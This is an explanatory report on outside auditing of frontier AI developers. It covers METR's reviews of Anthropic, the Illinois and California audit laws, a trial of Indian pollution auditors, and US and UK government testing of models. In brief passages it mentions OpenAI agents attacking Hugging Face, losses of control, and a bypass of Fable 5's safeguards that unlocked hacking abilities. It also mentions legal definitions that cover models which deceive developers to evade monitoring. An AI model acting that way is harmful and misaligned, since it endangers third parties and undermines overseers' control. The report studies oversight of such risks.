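In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take by itself. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits. For the later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". It barely reaches level 1, because a level 1 auditor would also have tested the model.

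The November assessment falls between levels 1 and 2. It lasted long enough for level 2, and the interviews and computing records are the kind of evidence that level requires. But METR relied heavily on figures that Anthropic had compiled, whereas a level 2 auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence and reruns a sample of the company's tests. METR also investigated only one question, so readers can learn little from the result about, for example, how well Anthropic protects its models from theft.

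Neither level would reliably expose a company that lied. After its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

The levels describe the auditor's evidence, which differs from what the public knows. METR saw far more in November than in October, but a reader who doesn't already trust METR's judgement gained much less from that access than METR did.

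### Auditing the whole company

METR's November question was about the company, and no test of a released model could have answered it. Anthropic's researchers use AI internally, including models that customers can't buy, so any acceleration happens inside the company first. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

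Brundage and colleagues make the general case for this approach. They describe an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but misleads people about the company as a whole. The company's best-known chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. A model that passed its audit may become dangerous when someone connects it to a new tool. Two components that are safe separately can cause harm together. A company may protect its public service well but guard its model weights badly, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

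The auditors should therefore examine the models, the systems around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Checking the hardware is useful partly because it can uncover what the documents leave out. If a company can't account for a large share of its computing power, it either has poor records or is hiding something.

Audit conclusions should also come with conditions, such as the version of the model and its safety settings, and should lapse when those change. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, checking again after every release or serious incident, and monitoring settings automatically. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. European regulators have a similar problem defining "substantial modification".

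The August review shows how quickly a conclusion can go out of date. METR judged the models that existed on 15 July, but by the time it published, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. METR had tested that model separately, but the review's finding of low risk didn't cover it. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it made as much progress in the eleven weeks METR spent there as it used to make in almost five months.

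### The terms on which developers let outsiders in

Developers usually give evaluators access under individual, confidential contracts, and can influence the timing and scope of an evaluation and what the evaluators publish. Brundage and colleagues see some movement towards openness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has issued initial best practices, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

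METR publishes the main terms of its work with Anthropic, which makes it possible to compare two engagements from the same autumn:

| | Misalignment review, October | Acceleration assessment, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | Internal data, the private report and about 15 employees |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any unpublished information |
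| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review that Anthropic could have blocked entirely was published in full, apart from small changes to wording and methodology that METR made after feedback. This is probably because it contained few secrets. A developer that lets reviewers see more will have more to redact, so better access doesn't automatically give the public more information.

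METR's two reviews of the August report appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the report. That was too late to delay a release, and METR has no power to demand a delay anyway. The reviews could still embarrass the company or lead it to change its next report.

Developers do have reason to worry about confidentiality. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to models that were already public. In the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies lend auditors secured computers or have them work on company premises, and show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team.

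Payment is less of a problem for METR than for New York's hiring auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. METR charged Anthropic nothing in November, and it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's pay should never depend on the result. They add that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still want to be invited back. Laws that require audits can also set rules on payment.

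Anthropic has promised better access from now on. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Jurkovic and colleagues started their review under the older terms and expect different ones in future.

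### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An outside reviewer also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the dismissals on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), and OpenAI explained them publicly a week later.

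*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't describe what the researchers had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in after the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's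 communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR could share something he shouldn't, and a company could use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for an inconvenient conversation. In either case, other employees now have a reason to tell reviewers less. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help honest employees and make it harder for a company to use confidentiality as a pretext. OpenAI hasn't cut METR off entirely. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

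### Does dependence on goodwill soften the findings?

Anthropic can stop inviting METR at any time, which gives METR an incentive to review it favorably. If that incentive were strong, METR's reviews should contain little that Anthropic would prefer not to have published.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak, because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

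METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report. It published both reviews and recommended that people read the original, so Anthropic couldn't erase the criticism by correcting the text. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for the November assessment, which suggests that a harsh review needn't end the relationship.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict both times it reviewed this risk, accepting in May that the risk was very low and in November that it had been low in July. A sceptic might suspect that METR was looking for an excuse to agree, but its explanation in May suggests otherwise. It said it had relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

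The dependence has had a clearer effect on what METR can publish. METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. A year later, METR's most important evidence was missing from its report. Competitors might have used that evidence to speed up their own work, which would harm safety as well as Anthropic's profits, and outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more.

Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists outside the companies can form their own views and people can tell good evaluators from "overly-friendly" ones. She accepted that some redactions are unavoidable. The November assessment still falls well short of what she wanted, although METR was open about how much was missing.

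A company could keep its secrets from competitors and still show the full report to someone who can act on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving unredacted audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full material from Anthropic.

METR's reviews are evidence about a company that chose to be reviewed and accepted some criticism, so they offer no assurance about developers that don't invite outside reviewers. A company that expected a much worse report would have good reason to keep METR out, and it can do so as long as reviews are voluntary.

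## The Illinois audit mandate and California's register of AI auditors

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor. Under two laws passed in September 2026, California will keep a register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, but it doesn't require any frontier developer to hire one.

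### Safety frameworks without an audit

The Illinois law builds on California's SB 53, passed in 2025, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers must update the framework every year and send regulators quarterly summaries. New York's RAISE Act, signed in late 2025 and later amended, imposes similar duties. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York also requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but the law firm Cooley finds no audit requirement in either the California or the New York law.

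*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. The checking is weak, however. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and they revealed very little.

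The incident reporting requirement has a gap too. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for reporting, even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Under the definition, which Illinois shares, theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. An incident without an injury counts only if it involves harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially increases such a risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that OpenAI did not have to report it.

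### Whom the Illinois Act covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The audit requirement applies only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without having to undergo an audit.

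The Act covers catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time.

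Each large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. They include how it defines dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

### The audit, clause by clause

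| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | An audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the developer first counts as large, if that is later | The developer can release models without waiting for the audit |
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | Nobody licenses or approves the auditor |
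| Method | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards those are for frontier AI |
| Independence | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result | The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes | Whether the auditor can test the model |
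| Publication | A summary and a redacted report on the developer's website within 30 days of receiving the report | The developer makes the redactions |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Whether the Attorney General acts on a bad report |

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, describe the method and the information reviewed, and sign the report.

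The right to "materials" is useful because an auditor who sees the unredacted risk report can compare it with the public one, as METR did at Anthropic. But the Act doesn't mention querying a model or retraining a copy, and the right to experiment looked most valuable in the research on access. Even the lowest of the proposed assurance levels for frontier audits includes tests of the model. The developer may also make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but strict restrictions could make it hard to check anything complicated.

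The developer sends state officials the same redacted report that the public sees, and the Act lets it keep the redactions even if officials ask for access. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, and the developer has to keep an unredacted copy until five years after the model is withdrawn. Still, the law could easily have included Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that some regulators should read the whole report.

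The audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported its incidents. The Act protects safety staff who warn the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not staff who warn only the auditor. An employee in the position Tomek Korbak describes, dismissed over how he communicated with METR, couldn't rely on that protection, though other whistleblower laws might still help him.

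The Act is almost entirely about transparency and doesn't require explainability or interpretability. It addresses human oversight mainly in the context of internal use, where the framework must cover the risk that a model gets around the people and programs monitoring it.

Fines are low for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 million (0.005% of revenue) for a first violation, while the EU's limit of 3% would be $600 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer could skip its first audit and pay no more than the audit would have cost. Bad publicity and the higher limit for later violations are probably better deterrents than the first fine.

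### An auditor can pass an unsafe model

Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the developer did what the Act required and followed the framework that the developer itself wrote. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) incorrectly says the law forces companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before the public can use them.

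Suppose two developers each have a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The first has promised in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for four weeks, and that the company won't release any model that gives expert-level help. This time the biologists get only three weeks. They find nothing alarming in the model, and the company releases it.

The second developer has promised only to assess biological risk by whatever methods it considers appropriate and to have senior managers review the results. Its staff test the model for an afternoon and get several worrying answers. The managers read them, decide the risk is acceptable and release the model.

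The auditor would probably report that the first company materially deviated from its own framework, and the company could then be fined. The second company can get a clean report because it followed its framework, even though its model is more dangerous. The Act sets no minimum length for a test and no maximum level of risk, though an auditor could object that the second company's framework is too vague to describe an approach at all.

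This gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can also change its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Act puts some limits on the second company. It has to publish its framework, so critics can see how little it promised, and its transparency report has to summarise its test results. If it told the public that the model posed no serious biological risk, it could break the ban on materially false or misleading statements, unless it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The auditor checks this too. A clean report is therefore decent evidence that a company kept its commitments, but readers need the framework to judge how strong those commitments were.

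From January 2027, the Act also bars large developers from developing or operating frontier models in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and no official judges the model, so the requirement is only a little like an approval.

### California's register and its voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. Although the laws have different purposes, supporters treated them as a pair. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, called them complementary in a letter to the legislature.

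California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. If a developer chose to hire someone to check its compliance with SB 53, that person would need to register. METR's reviews of Anthropic probably wouldn't count as covered audits, because they have mostly examined the company's claims about risk, not its legal compliance.

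To register, an auditor gives its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and its operating procedure. The agency doesn't test whether it is any good, and the register has to carry a notice that the state isn't endorsing anyone. The rules that apply afterwards are stricter:

- An auditor can't audit its own work or have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
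- Someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company can't audit it for 12 months after leaving.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended this for 12 months after it.
- The report has to describe what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access.
- The auditor has to keep its supporting records for ten years.

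Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting most of these requirements, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. That could make registering easier for big accounting firms than for a small group of AI researchers.

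AB 1405's requirement that auditors admit gaps is better than anything in the Illinois Act, which requires only a description of the method and the nature of the information reviewed. But a California auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations". These are auditors designated by the state because they have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. They can charge the companies they assess market rates, but their payment cannot depend on the result. They must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

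No developer has to use an auditor on California's register. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a framework for organisations that can test frontier models before release, but they can do so only if a developer invites them.

Early drafts gave developers a much stronger reason to do so. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models, and a developer sued for injury or damage could have used its certificate as a defence. Lawmakers first weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut, and later dropped it. A mid-2026 version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included a new state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard" that went beyond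 existing law, but lawmakers removed these too.

Protecting certified developers in court would have encouraged more developers to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome. This seems a sensible compromise, although it may leave the verifiers with few customers.

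Virginia is at an earlier stage. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Licensing could include a check on auditors' competence, which California's register lacks.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

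Illinois and California both forbid audit fees that depend on the result, but both let the audited company choose and pay the auditor. The best evidence on whether the fee ban is enough to keep auditors impartial comes from pollution control in India.

The state of Gujarat had required many factories to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. The auditors measured each factory's pollution and sent reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these factories. In the control group, 240 factories went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement:

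- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. According to the repeated measurements, 59% did. So of every 93 factories that auditors reported as within the limit, at least 52 were over it. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

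Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report that pollution was within the limit when it was actually over. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so a few dishonest auditors are unlikely to explain the difference. Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

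A ban on result-dependent fees wouldn't have fixed the old system, because an auditor who wanted the same client next year already had a reason to report good news. The Illinois auditor will be in a similar position:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
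| Who repeats part of the work | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers | Nobody |

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Smoke is also easier to measure again than the quality of a company's risk management. But a second team could repeat parts of an AI audit. It could rerun a sample of the developer's tests, or pick five release decisions and check whether managers had the results when they decided.

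METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic counts in favour of the Illinois approach. But METR took no payment for its November assessment, and a developer that wants to avoid criticism can hire a different auditor.

Supporters of private audits often appeal to auditors' concern for their reputation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms and mentions Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The threat of collapse evidently didn't deter Andersen. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the same clients. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. Illinois has none of these safeguards for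 AI audits, unless a court reads the ban on financial interests broadly enough to cover consulting.

### California's proposal for state-assigned evaluators

On 7 December 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers instead of letting the developers choose their own. The bill would define these developers by whether they spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, not by revenue, so it would cover a start-up that spends that much but has no sales.

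The bill would also make developers assess catastrophic risks before they use a model internally, not only before release. They would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would expand the definition of a critical incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the state's emergency office could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. This would be something close to an approval regime in reverse, because a developer could go ahead until the state told it to stop.

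A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to make monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers. These reports would give outsiders some of the evidence on computing power that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have.

Having the state assign evaluators addresses one of the problems in Gujarat. Their independence will also depend on who pays them, how long they stay at one company and whether they can work there afterwards. Evaluators who spend years in a company's office may come to share its views, which is less likely for those who visit once a year.

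### Capacity, cost and box-ticking

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, compares it with the safeguards governments built so that people could trust cars, electricity and air travel. Those safeguards drew on decades of accidents and measurements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. There is also little agreement on which risks matter most.

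That is a stronger objection to certifying models as safe than to the Illinois audit. An auditor can check whether a four-week test lasted four weeks without first settling how best to evaluate models. But an audit limited to such questions risks becoming box-ticking, where the auditor confirms that a policy exists, that somebody signed it and that a meeting took place, but never asks whether the test could have detected a problem. Auditors could ask better questions as part of the required assessment of internal controls, and much will depend on whether the first few do.

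Albergotti objects that oversight of AI may be impossible or too expensive, and that such laws become outdated almost immediately. The objection about expense isn't convincing in Illinois, where even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest covered company 0.2% of its revenue. His point about outdated laws is stronger, because a fixed computing threshold may soon miss dangerous models trained with less computing power. The audit should become outdated more slowly, since developers have to review their frameworks every year. That flexibility comes from letting developers write their own rules, which is also the law's main weakness.

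Finding enough auditors may be harder than paying them. Few organisations have tested frontier models with substantial access, and developers hire from the same small pool of experts. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Illinois needs auditors by 2028, a year before California's register has to open. If specialists are scarce, general auditing firms with a few contracted AI experts could meet the competence rule and take much of the work.

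Developers mainly worry about what happens to the findings. Cooley tells its clients that an audit can reassure customers and investors and catch weaknesses early, but that the report could also show regulators where to look and be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but if a company ran its most candid risk discussions through its lawyers, the auditor might never see them.

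Developers also face different rules in each state, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Illinois partly addresses this by letting a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document that the state has recognised as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules would need to require independent audits at least about as strict as those in Illinois. Congress could also override the states. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If it passed in 2027, it might block Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit began.

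## Government testing of frontier models before release in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments test frontier models themselves, often before the public can use them. Developers don't choose or pay these testers, although they will choose and pay the auditors in Illinois. But neither country requires developers to hand over their models, so government testers need the developers' cooperation, as METR does.

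### The two institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. CAISI started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since then.

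Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements in May 2026. They agreed to let government scientists check new models before release for cyberattack vulnerabilities, military misuse and other national security problems. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department soon removed this description from its website. The agreements may well still be in force, but outsiders now have less information for judging whether the companies keep to them.

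Results from early access can soon understate a model's abilities, because the developer may still be improving it. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release in April 2026 and reported that the model could not complete one of the institute's two simulated networks. Within weeks, a newer version of the model had completed both, according to the institute's update.

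### What the order of 2 June 2026 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two weeks after postponing it over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Much of the order is about protecting government computers and critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. Section 3 deals with frontier models. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

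It tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Training compute and revenue, which determine who is covered in Illinois, don't matter here. A model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

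The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days under rules that protect the developer's secrets, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen their own defences. Under the text, the 30 days come before the planned release to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The government could therefore have the model considerably more than 30 days before the public does.

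Section 3 of the order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model couldn't use the order to challenge the decision in court.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

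| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Those above a classified threshold for cyber ability |
| What developers must do | Report their training plans, how they protect model weights and the results of their safety tests | Nothing |
| What the government can get | Information about the model | Access to the model, if the developer agrees |
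| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) calls the new plan more or less the same as Biden's. That is fair for the voluntary testing, which CAISI's predecessor already did, but not for Biden's mandatory reporting. Mandatory reporting gives the government information even from developers who would rather not share any, while testers with access to a model can find abilities that its developer missed or left out.

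Neither order required a model to explain its outputs, and the 2026 order sets no rules for human oversight. Its benchmarks measure a model's capabilities but don't measure how well people can control it.

### What the government stopped publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

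Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid them. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August about the missing publications and CAISI's lack of a permanent leader. CAISI had lost a new head, the AI researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job.

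The government finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself, so observers had expected to see it. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all commented on a draft.

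On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those attending. Companies that weren't invited didn't know what the framework contained, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). A start-up whose next model might be covered would therefore know less about the process than its established competitors.

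Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and soon sued. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the nonprofit's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the framework was still unpublished a few days before the government released 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in those pages.

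On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

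The office cited three exemptions for that document, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and the government's internal deliberations. The first is surprising because the White House official's comment in August implied that the framework wasn't classified. The third seems a poor fit for a finished document that officials have discussed with half a dozen companies.

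### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out creating a licence, the Commerce Department used a different power to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic said the ban was so broad that it had to switch the models off for everyone.

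Fable 5 was built on Mythos and had safeguards to keep ordinary users from using Mythos's hacking abilities. The department's letter gave no details, but Anthropic said officials had told it about a way around those safeguards. The company replied that the technique was narrow, unlocked Mythos's abilities in only one instance, and could get similar results from models the government had not put controls on, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied this standard to everyone.

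The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. The two commercial models had needed a licence for 18 days, although the June order had avoided creating a licence requirement.

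Outsiders disagreed about the reason for the controls. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and some people saw the controls as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, couldn't tell whether they were an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had brought them on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Any of these explanations could be right. Without published criteria or detailed reasons, the public can't tell a justified safety decision from retaliation, and the government can't easily show that it wasn't retaliating.

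Officials were more involved in other developers' releases afterwards. The government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI worked closely with officials before the model's debut on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

### The British test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

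The British institute still publishes its findings. On 1 December 2026 it reported how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range". A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely check whether a model can carry out an attack by itself.

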